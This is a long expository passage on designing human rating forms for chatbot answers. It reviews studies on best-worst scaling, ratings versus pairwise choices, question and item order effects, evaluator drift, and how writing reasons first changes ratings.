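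Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured reliability by splitting the annotations into random halves and comparing the two resulting rankings of terms. With the same number of annotations, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong" (0.79 versus 0.17). Best-worst scaling needed about 30% as many annotations to match the reliability of the full set of ratings.

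That saving might not carry over to chatbot answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a judgment of four terms as one annotation, the same as a rating of one term. The extra reading takes little time when the items are single words, but four long chatbot answers take about four times as long to read as one, and the evaluator has to keep them all in mind.

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) compared three rating methods on the outputs of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Online workers judged 100 outputs from each system, with three workers per output. The first method was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed score and workers give double that score to a sentence that seems twice as good. The third, RankME, extends magnitude estimation by having workers score the systems' outputs relative to each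 other. The table shows the agreement between workers (intraclass correlations), first when they judged three qualities of each output in one task and then when each quality had its own task.

| Quality judged | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07, then 0.12 | −0.03, then 0.27 | 0.11, then 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.02, then 0.41 | 0.22, then 0.60 | 0.10, then 0.68 |
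| Informativeness | 0.93, then 0.78 | 0.59, then 0.79 | 0.72, then 0.82 |

RankME did best when workers rated each quality in a separate task, but comparing outputs explains only part of its advantage. For overall quality, replacing the six-point scale with magnitude estimation raised agreement from 0.41 to 0.60, and having workers compare outputs as well raised it to 0.68. Separating the questions made a larger difference than either change. However, the six-point scale was the best method for informativeness when workers judged all the qualities together. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) later used RankME to rank 20 systems and a baseline, with workers comparing five outputs at a time.

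### When ratings and choices disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared ratings with pairwise choices, using answers from a chatbot-style model, Alpaca-7B. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators saw pairs of answers to the same instruction and chose the better one or called them equal. For 500 pairs, Bansal and colleagues then checked whether the ratings implied the same verdict as the choice.

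| Ratings and choice | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but a preference in the choice | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" in the choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

The roughly 60% disagreement rate that Bansal and colleagues emphasise exaggerates the conflict between the two methods, because in most of these cases one method gave a tie and the other did not. The methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of the pairs, though that is about a third of the pairs for which both gave a winner.

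Some of the reversals are probably ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's choices matched the majority choice of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side said "equal". Asking the same question again in the same form would therefore also have produced many mismatches. The inconsistent pairs also tended to be closer in quality, as one would expect if people were nearly indifferent between them.

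Bansal and colleagues also suggest that people weigh qualities differently when rating answers than when choosing between them. In their summary, annotators rate denser answers higher but favour accuracy when choosing. One of their examples shows the opposite. Annotators chose the denser answer and found the alternative dull, but in the ratings they marked the denser answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. The format plausibly changes what people attend to, but these data don't establish how.

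The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of Alpaca, each of which generated 64 answers and returned the one a scoring model ranked highest. One scoring model was trained on ratings and the other on choices, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Human evaluators compared each version's answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 553 new instructions. When the evaluators made choices, the version trained on choices beat the OpenAI model 11.2 percentage points more often than plain Alpaca did, and the version trained on ratings 5.3 points more often. When they gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for the version trained on choices and 5.0 for the version trained on ratings.

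A clear lead became a near tie, so the form's effect seems to depend on which systems are being rated. The evidence is moderate, because with 553 instructions chance could move each win rate by about four points either way.

### Two answers that both get a 4

A small example shows why ratings can tie when choices don't. Suppose again that evaluators round exact opinions to the nearest point, this time on the 1 to 5 scale of the invented form:

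| Pair | Exact opinions | Ratings | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good answers | 3.7 and 4.2 | 4 and 4 | The second |
| Two poor answers | 1.7 and 2.2 | 2 and 2 | The second |
| One poor, one good | 1.7 and 4.2 | 2 and 4 | The second |

If everyone holds exactly these opinions, the two good answers will get the same ratings no matter how many people rate them, even though everyone will choose the second over the first. But people make the same choice in every row, so their choices don't show that both answers in the middle row are poor, or that the gap between the answers in the bottom row is five times as large as in the others.

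Evaluators' opinions vary, which helps average ratings show the difference between the two good answers. If opinions of each answer vary independently around the values in the table with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 62% of evaluators will still give both good answers a 4. Others will give the weaker one a 3 or the stronger one a 5, so the mean ratings will be about 3.75 and 4.15, a difference that would be visible with a large group of evaluators. With only three evaluators, there is about a one in four chance that all of them give both answers a 4. If evaluators chose between the two answers directly, about 88% would prefer the stronger one.

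People often prefer one of two answers that received equal scores. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of rated and compared chatbot answers, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

The better format therefore depends on the decision. A team picking between two good versions of a chatbot will usually learn more from comparisons. But it needs ratings to decide whether the chatbot is good enough to release, because the winner of a comparison may still be bad. Ratings also make it easier to add a new system later, as long as the form stays the same. With comparisons, raters have to compare the new system with at least some of the old ones.

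Comparing systems in pairs can also require many judgments. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Teams can compare only a sample of the pairs if they use a statistical method such as TrueSkill, which updates an estimate of each system's strength after every comparison. When Novikova and colleagues reduced their RankME data to wins, losses and ties and applied TrueSkill, they got the same rankings as from the full scores, though this was an easy test because there were only three systems.

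### When more than one rating is defensible

Ratings and choices both usually require the evaluator to give one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice and offers an alternative, the "response set", in which the evaluator marks every answer that seems reasonable.

Suppose 100 evaluators must say whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, and all of them say no. Perhaps nobody could see it as toxic, or perhaps 40 thought both answers were reasonable and chose "no" because they had to pick one. The forced answers are the same in both cases, but response sets, which list every answer each person finds reasonable, would include "yes" for 40 people in the second case and for nobody in the first. An early version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) proves that response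 sets cannot be recovered from forced answers alone, even if nobody makes mistakes, unless the form has a separate option for every possible set.

Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question lets evaluators record that both answers seem reasonable, as long as they use it only for that purpose. A five-point scale is harder to fix because it has only five options for 31 possible combinations of reasonable ratings, or 15 if the ratings must be consecutive. It would be simpler to let evaluators mark a range, such as 3 to 4.

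Forced answers can also distort comparisons between people and AI judges. If people and a model both find "yes" and "no" reasonable, but people lean towards "no" when forced and the model leans towards "yes", they will seem to disagree when they don't. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method of choosing an AI judge using forced answers could select one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. The 31% is a difference in performance between AI judges, not a change in people's own ratings.

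On the invented form, an evaluator who finds 3 and 4 equally defensible has to pick one and then justify it. If they pick 4, they will probably write down the answer's merits and leave out the faults that made 3 just as reasonable, so a reader of the form couldn't tell that they were undecided.

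## How do earlier questions and earlier items change the next rating?

An evaluator using the invented form reads one chatbot answer after another, and many real forms also ask about several qualities of each answer. A question order effect occurs when earlier questions change the answer to a later one, such as when a helpfulness rating depends on whether the evaluator has already rated accuracy. An item order effect occurs when an item's rating depends on the items before it or on its position in the series. Most of the evidence on question order comes from surveys, while the evidence on item order comes mainly from annotators, people paid to label or rate texts.

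### Why an earlier answer could matter

Assimilation moves a judgment towards whatever the person has just considered, and contrast moves it away. Suppose an evaluator reads an answer full of errors and then a mediocre one. With assimilation, the evaluator is still looking for errors and gives the mediocre answer a 2, whereas with contrast, the answer looks good by comparison and gets a 4.

Anchoring is a kind of assimilation that starts from a number. Someone who has just entered a 2 may start from 2 when scoring the next answer and adjust too little. People also want to be consistent, so an evaluator who has given an answer 2 for accuracy may hesitate to give it 5 for overall quality. The norm against repeating oneself, which Bradburn used to explain answers about marriage and happiness, counteracts this desire for consistency.

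Together, these processes can explain almost any result after the fact, so a team designing a form needs to know which ones are strong enough to change ratings noticeably.

### Marriage and life as a whole

Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) ran the best-known experiment on this subject. According to Klein and colleagues (2018) in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project, 100 people rated their satisfaction with their relationship and with their life as a whole, in one order or the other. The experiment also included two variations with the relationship question first. In one, a shared introduction presented the two questions as a pair. In the other, the question about life as a whole included an instruction to leave out the relationship, since people had already reported on it.

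| Version | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|
| General question first | 0.32 |
| Relationship question first | 0.67 |
| Relationship question first, shared introduction | 0.18 |
| Relationship question first, told to leave it out | 0.20 |

The usual explanation is that asking about the relationship first brings it to mind, so it counts for more in the general answer. When the two questions share an introduction, they sound like parts of one conversation, and people avoid repeating themselves. The correlation between the answers was then about as low as when people were explicitly told to leave the relationship out, which suggests that they were leaving it out on their own.

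When three specific questions came before the general one, the correlation was 0.46 without the shared introduction and 0.48 with it. After several questions about parts of their lives, people probably took "life as a whole" as a request to sum those parts up. This version most resembles a rating form that lists several criteria and ends with an overall score.

The original study was small, and the difference between 0.32 and 0.67 was very uncertain. Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7,460 people. The correlation was 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with the general question first, a small difference in the opposite direction. Only 2 of 59 samples showed a significant effect in the original direction. Most participants had done other tasks beforehand, which might have obscured the effect. But among the 470 who answered these questions first, the correlation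 was 0.41 in both orders. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in a replication database, lists this as the only replication and records it as failed.

So asking about a part before the whole probably has little effect on how strongly the two ratings correlate, at least for relationships and life satisfaction. Klein and colleagues did not retest the shared introduction or the instruction to leave the relationship out. The instruction may well still work, because it changes the question.

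### Order effects that have held up

Some order effects on opinions are much more robust. In a 1979 American survey by Schuman and Presser, 60.7% of people said a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. The figure was 48.1% among people who had first answered a question about abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support for abortion in the case of a defect was nearly the same in either order (84% and 83%).

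Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated this experiment with 14 samples from 12 countries. Support for the married woman fell in every country except Japan when the question about a defect came first. It fell by 10.2 and 5.5 points in the two American samples, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. The median drop across the 14 samples was about 10.5 points.

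The cause of this effect is less clear. People might assume that the second question is about a woman whose baby is healthy, since they have already answered about the other case. But when other researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. Contrast is another possibility, because wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason right after a stronger one. Yet the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where each reason had about the same support when its question came first. A team can therefore find a reliable order effect without knowing its cause.

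A sense of fairness can also make people's answer to one question affect their answer to the next. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters, but 73% said so after first answering whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, an earlier replication project, retested 13 effects with 6,344 people, and ten replicated consistently. Klein and colleagues' description of the project's data lists this kind of order effect and anchoring among the 13, and both were among the ten that replicated consistently.

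Stark and colleagues retested a similar effect about money in politics. In 1947, 13% of Americans said businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns when that question came first, compared with 24% when it followed the same question about labour unions. Support for union spending was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it came second. In 2014, the corresponding shifts were about 5 and 6 points. The effect appeared in most countries where people favoured one group over the other, but in none of the four samples where they favoured neither.

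An evaluator might apply the same sort of fairness to chatbots. If they took a point off one answer for giving no sources, they may feel obliged to take a point off the next answer that gives none, even if they would otherwise have overlooked the omission. This is only an analogy, since nobody in these surveys was scoring anything.

In the study by Stark and colleagues, question order changed how many people agreed but hardly changed how the countries compared. For the four questions, the correlation between countries' results in the two orders ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. If chatbots are like countries in this way, a team that always uses the same order will usually rank the chatbots correctly. But the countries were far apart, with support for the married woman ranging from 41% to 93% when that question came first. Two versions of one chatbot may differ by much less than the order effect,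 in which case their ranking could reverse if the order affected one version slightly more than the other.

### Accuracy, tone and overall quality

Suppose a form asks people to rate a chatbot answer's accuracy, tone and overall quality. The effects of question order described below are predictions, because no experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to different orders of these questions.

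Let the overall score be a weighted average of accuracy, tone and everything else, such as completeness. If these qualities vary equally and independently across answers, and evaluators rate accuracy without error, the correlation between accuracy and the overall score is

$$\frac{w_A}{\sqrt{w_A^2 + w_T^2 + w_R^2}}$$

where the *w*s are the weights of accuracy, tone and the rest. In the table below, the weights are invented. Answer X deserves 2 for accuracy, 5 for tone and 4 for the rest, and answer Y deserves 5, 2 and 3.

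| Form | Weights: accuracy, tone, rest | X overall | Y overall | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score first | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Overall last, read as a summary | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Overall last, read as "everything else" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If evaluators read the last question as a summary, the qualities they have just rated count for more, and the correlations between those ratings and the final score rise. If they read it as "everything else", the correlations drop sharply and X overtakes Y. For answers that are worse on the listed criteria than on other qualities, the average final score falls if evaluators summarise and rises if they leave those criteria out.

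Evaluators seem more likely to read the last question as asking for a summary, because it follows two criteria and uses the word "overall". The failed replication suggests that the earlier questions would change the overall rating only slightly. Most people probably think of their relationship anyway when they judge their lives, so asking about it first brings nothing new to mind. Similarly, asking about accuracy first might change the overall rating little, while asking about tone could matter more, because many evaluators would otherwise ignore tone.

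Putting the overall score first can also distort the ratings of the parts. An evaluator who has given an answer 4 overall may give it 4 for tone to be consistent, when they would otherwise have given it 3. This also raises the correlation between the overall score and the part ratings, so a team could find the same correlation in both orders even though each order had distorted the scores. To check for distortion, the team would need one group that gives only the overall score and another that rates only the parts.

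*Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026), a paper on consumer ratings, cites work by Mehr and Simmons in which rating specific attributes first significantly changed people's overall satisfaction. In the RankME experiment, workers agreed much more about the overall quality of computer-written sentences when they rated each criterion in a separate task. This is consistent with ratings on the same form influencing each other, but separate tasks also let people concentrate on one criterion at a time.

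*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) reports such correlations for answers that people or language models wrote from a set of retrieved documents. Online workers compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on six specific qualities and overall. The rank correlation between the overall choice and the specific ones ranged from 0.36 for consistent style to 0.52 for staying on topic. These figures can't show how much of the correlation comes from asking about all the qualities together, because good answers may really be good in several ways at once.

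*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested whether the order of criteria changes AI ratings. Four OpenAI models scored venture summaries on eight criteria, then scored them again with the criteria in a different order. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave significantly different scores on all eight criteria, GPT-5 on five and GPT-5-mini on four. This is a good reason to randomise the order of criteria for AI judges, but it is weak evidence about people, who don't process a form the way a language model does.

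### Five versions of a labelling form

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of question order with annotators, in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They recruited 917 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a form. The annotators labeled tweets, not AI outputs, and gave yes-or-no answers rather than ratings for whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet.

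| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Splitting the labels across two screens made a larger difference than swapping their order. On the single screen, annotators could tick every label that applied, but some may have ticked one and moved on (satisficing). Seeing both labels at once may also have made annotators think harder about how they differ. Kern and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, and they regret not including a single-screen version with the boxes in the opposite order.

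When annotators answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next, question order had almost no effect on offensive labels. Hate speech labels were 1.4 percentage points less common when that question came second, but the evidence for this effect is weak. Kern and colleagues report a *t* statistic of 5.93, which would make the difference very unlikely to be chance but is hard to reconcile with the percentages. Treating all 18,000 or so annotations as independent gives a *t* of about 2, and differences in strictness between annotators would normally lower it.

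An earlier experiment found a larger order effect. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes the study, in which 1,007 annotators each labelled 20 tweets. According to Kern and colleagues, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

When annotators judged all their tweets for one label before starting on the other, they applied each label less often if it came second. The drop was 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. By then they had already judged up to 50 tweets and were seeing the same ones again, so they may have been tired or less shocked by the tweets.

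Kern and colleagues also trained a separate BERT model, an early type of language model often adapted to classify text, on the labels from each version. They tested the models on labels pooled from all five versions and averaged each model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 0.77 and the others scored 0.79 to 0.80. The single-screen model was at a disadvantage because four-fifths of the test labels came from forms with separate screens. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.70.

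So the form changed the models only slightly, while the labels for individual tweets differed more between versions. Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from different versions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For hate speech, alpha was only 0.48 to 0.60. Much of this disagreement would probably have arisen even with the same form, since two groups of three people often disagree about hate speech. We can't tell how much the form added without comparing two groups that used the same version.

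### The item just before

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) provides direct evidence about ratings of AI outputs. The researchers reanalysed scores that online workers had given to machine translations of Spanish news into English. Workers scored how well each translation captured the meaning of a human reference translation, using a 100-point slider that started in the middle. At least 15 workers scored each batch of 100 translations, all in the same order. The workers gave no written justifications, which might make carry-over from one rating to the next stronger.

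Mathur and colleagues estimated the equation

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is worker *i*'s score for translation *t*, and $Y_{i,t-1}$ is their score for the previous one. $G_t$ is the translation's quality, estimated from the average score of many workers, and $\eta$ is random error. If workers judged every translation on its own merits, $\beta_1$ would be zero. A positive value means assimilation, and a negative value means contrast or something similar. A lenient worker gives high scores to consecutive items, which would look like assimilation, so Mathur and colleagues first rescaled each worker's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

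For the most reliable workers, $\beta_1$ was 0.030, so after a translation they had scored one standard deviation higher, they scored the next one 0.03 standard deviations higher on average. That would be 0.03 points on the invented form if its standard deviation were 1 point. For workers who had failed the quality checks, $\beta_1$ was 0.192, about six times as large. A careless worker may well leave the slider near its last position instead of judging the new translation.

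In another comparison, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one, whereas the regression predicts a difference of about 0.07. The regression may understate the effect because it measured quality by the average score from workers who had all seen the same previous translation, so that average included some of the carry-over. The 0.18 figure may overstate the effect because the translations that followed good ones might, by chance, have been better. The true effect is probably between the two.

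Adding workers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the items in the same order. Averaging the scores of 15 workers, instead of using one worker's score, shrank the gap only from 0.18 to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a different random order. A given answer then follows a good one for some workers and a bad one for others, so the carry-over tends to cancel out. Even with a shared order, the researchers don't expect much effect on the ranking of translation systems, because each system's outputs follow a random mix of other outputs. Scores for individual translations are more likely to be biased, which matters if developers use them to train a model.

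In two other datasets, Mathur and colleagues found dependence in the opposite direction. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events happened first. After excluding workers who had given the same label throughout, logistic regressions gave a $\beta_1$ of −0.19 for the first task and −0.51 for the second, so the odds of choosing a label were about 17% and 40% lower if the worker had just chosen it. This could be explained by contrast or by the gambler's fallacy, in which people who have just answered "true" feel that a "false" is due.

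Whether a rating moves toward or away from the previous one may depend on the response format. With only two labels, raters can easily notice a run of identical answers and find it suspicious, while on a slider they don't expect scores to alternate. This is a guess, because the tasks also differed in other ways. When workers rated emotions in news headlines from 0 to 100, the better workers' ratings showed no significant dependence on their previous ones. Those workers rated other emotions between ratings of the same emotion, which may have interrupted the carry-over.

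In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported a contrast effect in their own ratings, saying that after several highly subjective texts in a row they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, but each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects could have caused some of the disagreement between annotators.

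Both processes may affect the same evaluator, with the previous answer's quality pushing the next rating away and the previous rating pulling it closer. The equation measures only their net effect. A team could separate them by including both the previous answer's quality and the evaluator's previous rating in the equation, if these are not too closely correlated.

The order of answers within a pair can also affect which one evaluators choose. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, workers judged 377 pairs in both orders. Their agreement was 0.18 and 0.20 in the separate orders and 0.18 in both together. Combining the orders would have lowered agreement if most workers had favoured whichever answer came first, so any such preference was weak. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference slightly favoured the second answer, though the second answers may have been better.

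### Fatigue, learning and contrast

Ratings can also change gradually over a session. Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025) summarises a 2024 follow-up to the hate speech experiments, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, which Beck wrote with Eckman and others. The more tweets annotators had labelled, the less likely they were to label the next one as hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically significant but small.

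Tired annotators might say "no" because it takes less thought. Annotators might also learn the definitions and apply them more strictly. Or the tweets they have already seen might make the next one look mild, which would be contrast. All three would reduce the number of labels, so the decline alone can't distinguish them. They do make different predictions about other things:

| Explanation | Accuracy over the session | After a long break | Effect of the previous item |
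|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Falls | Recovers | None in particular |
| Learning | Rises, then levels off | Mostly stays | None in particular |
| Contrast | No steady trend if the order is random | Absent for the first item | Lower ratings after a better item |

Mathur and colleagues divided each batch of machine translation scores into thirds. Among the most reliable workers, dependence on the previous score ($\beta_1$) fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. These workers seem to have relied on the previous score while they were still learning to use the scale. Fatigue would more likely have increased this dependence. The rejected workers showed no steady change.

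If everyone sees the items in the same order, a team can't tell whether later scores are lower because the evaluators changed or because the later answers are worse. Randomizing the order for each evaluator makes early and late answers equally good on average, so a steady decline in scores means that the evaluators have changed. To tell whether they are tiring or learning, the team also needs answers whose quality it already knows, such as answers with planted errors, spread through the session. Evaluators will miss more of the errors as they go on if they are tiring, and fewer if they are learning.

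Agreement between evaluators can miss a shift in their ratings over a session. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* compared agreement on the first seven pairs in each worker's questionnaire with agreement on the other eight. It averaged 0.19 in the first half and 0.20 in the second, so workers did not become noticeably more erratic. But if every evaluator became half a point stricter over a session, agreement within each half could stay the same while the average rating fell. The session was also short, with fifteen pairs taking about 25 minutes.

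Repeating items can reveal that kind of shift. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about manipulation and persuasion among teenagers, annotators labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers. Because the texts are identical, a change in the average label must come from the annotators. This design can't distinguish fatigue from learning, and some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers.

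Hidden repeats scattered through the task are harder to recognise. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used 80 of them to check the consistency of two annotators, who labelled examples of antithesis in research papers based partly on whether they found each example annoying. One annotator repeated their original label 61 times and the other 67 times. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which looks like ordinary inconsistency rather than drift.

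The second annotator's "annoying" labels became more common all at once, between two batches labelled on different days. On comparable items, the rate rose from 5.6% in the earlier batch to 10.0% in the later one, and it was flat within each batch. That pattern doesn't fit growing irritation, gradual fatigue or gradual learning. The annotator may have applied a different standard on the second day. A team that rates one chatbot on Monday and another on Tuesday could mistake such a change for a difference between the chatbots.

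Researchers can test carry-over directly by controlling what people see first. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check ten figures for carbon emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They randomly assigned people to see first three figures that were either all correct or all wrong. Differences in how the two groups treat the later figures must come from that early experience, since fatigue would affect both groups alike. The paper's main findings concern other parts of the experiment, but the same design would suit chatbot answers. Half the evaluators could start with three poor answers and half with three good ones, and everyone could then rate the same answers.

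Such a test would need several thousand ratings to reliably detect a dependence of 0.03 standard deviations on the previous item, but only a few hundred to detect a shift as large as the one among the rejected translation workers. A small team is better off giving each evaluator a different random order and mixing the chatbots within every session, which spreads drift and carry-over across all the chatbots without the team having to measure either.

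## What happens to a rating when people give their reasons first?

Suppose the invented form put the text box before the 1 to 5 scale, so evaluators had to explain what they thought of a chatbot's answer before scoring it. They would have no number to defend yet, but what they wrote could influence the number they chose. Psychologists have studied this order since the 1980s, though the people in these studies were not rating AI outputs. They were often students who judged things such as jam, university courses and posters.

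### Jams and courses

The best-known experiments are in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In the first, 49 students tasted five brands of strawberry jam and rated how much they liked each. Trained experts had already ranked the brands, and the five ranged from first place to around 45th. Before giving their ratings, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The other half, the control group, wrote down why they had chosen their university subject.

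The psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who demonstrate the experiment in a teaching video, describe precautions that keep students from feeling watched. The experimenter tells the student that the written reasons are only for organising their thoughts, and later throws the reasons away. A second experimenter, who doesn't know which group the student is in, hands out a form with 9-point scales. The student fills it in alone and puts it in a covered box.

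Ben Newell and David Shanks, two psychologists who criticise the study, give its main results in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an excerpt from their 2023 book. The average correlation between a student's ranking of the jams and the experts' ranking was 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 among those who had written about the jams. For five jams without ties, the rank correlation is

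$$1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{20}$$

where *d* is the difference between a jam's place in the two rankings. A student who swapped two neighbouring jams would get 0.9, and students who ordered the jams at random would average 0. The students who gave reasons therefore agreed with the experts only slightly more than chance would produce.

In the second experiment, 243 students judged courses they could take. Some analysed the reasons for their preferences, others evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of analysis led to choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. The experiment used student evaluations of the courses as its measure of expert opinion.

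Wilson and Schooler think the two tasks did harm in different ways. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Evaluating many attributes can make judgments more moderate, so that people distinguish less between good and bad options. A form that lists many criteria before the overall score could also cause the second problem. An evaluator who has just given a chatbot answer good marks for nine qualities may hesitate to give it a 1 overall, even if it failed on the tenth, safety, by recommending a dangerous dose.

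### Posters to take home

A later experiment tested whether people come to regret judgments they make this way. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 female students five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half the students described why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters anonymously and, as a surprise gift, chose one to take home. An average of 25 days later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for.

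| | Control group | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took an art poster home | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction (standardised, average near 0) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Writing reasons did not significantly raise or lower the ratings overall. It lowered ratings of the art posters and raised ratings of the humorous ones, shrinking the art posters' lead from 3.2 points to 0.6. The most popular humorous poster overtook the Van Gogh. A team that compared only the average ratings with and without written reasons would have missed these changes.

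Wilson and colleagues explain the change with the example of someone who likes a Monet painting. When asked why, this person may struggle to describe its appeal but find it easy to say that some colours are unattractive and that a haystack is a boring subject. After writing this down, they conclude that they don't like the painting very much. Their reasons are sincere but don't accurately represent what caused their first reaction.

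The students' written reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), although the control group didn't much like these posters. For the art posters, the two counts were closer (1.59 and 1.20). The attitudes an assistant inferred from each student's reasons correlated closely with the ratings that student then gave (an average within-student correlation of 0.93).

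The evidence on regret is weaker. Wilson and colleagues argue that people forget their reasons once the poster is on the wall, and their usual taste returns. If so, giving reasons should make people unhappy only if it led them to take a humorous poster. But students who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than control students who took one (−0.10 against 0.23). The groups were too small to settle this, and students' own choice of poster determined which group they were in. Students who gave reasons were less satisfied on average, but it isn't clear that a temporary change of taste was the cause.

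### Is an expert the right judge of jam?

A student who prefers the 24th-ranked jam to the top-ranked one hasn't obviously made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues raise this objection to their own earlier work, and it is why they measured satisfaction in the poster study. How much the objection matters for AI outputs depends on the question. A chemist's opinion is a good standard for judging a chatbot's answer about a liquid's boiling point, but a professional comedian's ranking may be irrelevant if a team wants to know which of two jokes its users will enjoy.

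Halberstadt and Wilson (2008), in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, similarly distinguish preferences, such as which sports team someone likes, from predictions, such as whether that team will win its next game. Only predictions can turn out to be wrong. A helpfulness rating mixes the two, since the evaluator has to judge both whether the answer will work and whether it is pleasant to read. Giving reasons may harm more than pure preferences. Halberstadt and Wilson cite a study by Halberstadt and Green in which explicit reasoning impaired judgments of Olympic dives, even though diving has official scoring rules.

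Even if we accept the experts as the standard, a correlation of 0.11 could arise in two ways. The students who gave reasons might all have moved towards the same poor criterion, such as how chunky the jam was, or each might have chosen a different one, so that their ratings scattered. Averaging several evaluators' ratings removes much of the scatter but none of the shared shift. We can't tell from the average correlations which happened with the jams. In the poster study there was clearly a shared shift, because the group averages moved.

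### Small samples and few replications

With about 25 students in each group, the size of the jam effect is very uncertain. If individual students' correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.5, as they would for random orderings of five jams, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.44 would run from about 0.15 to 0.7. The effect is probably not zero, but it could be a third of the reported size. The students also tasted only five jams, and the effect might differ for jams whose merits are easier to describe. Testing more students on the same five jams would not show whether it does. The poster study has the same limitation because it compared only two kinds of poster.

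No one seems to have published a direct replication of the jam study. FORRT's list of replication attempts for findings from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published the study, has no entry for it, though such lists can miss studies. The failed replication of another small study, the experiment on relationships and life satisfaction, is a reason for caution.

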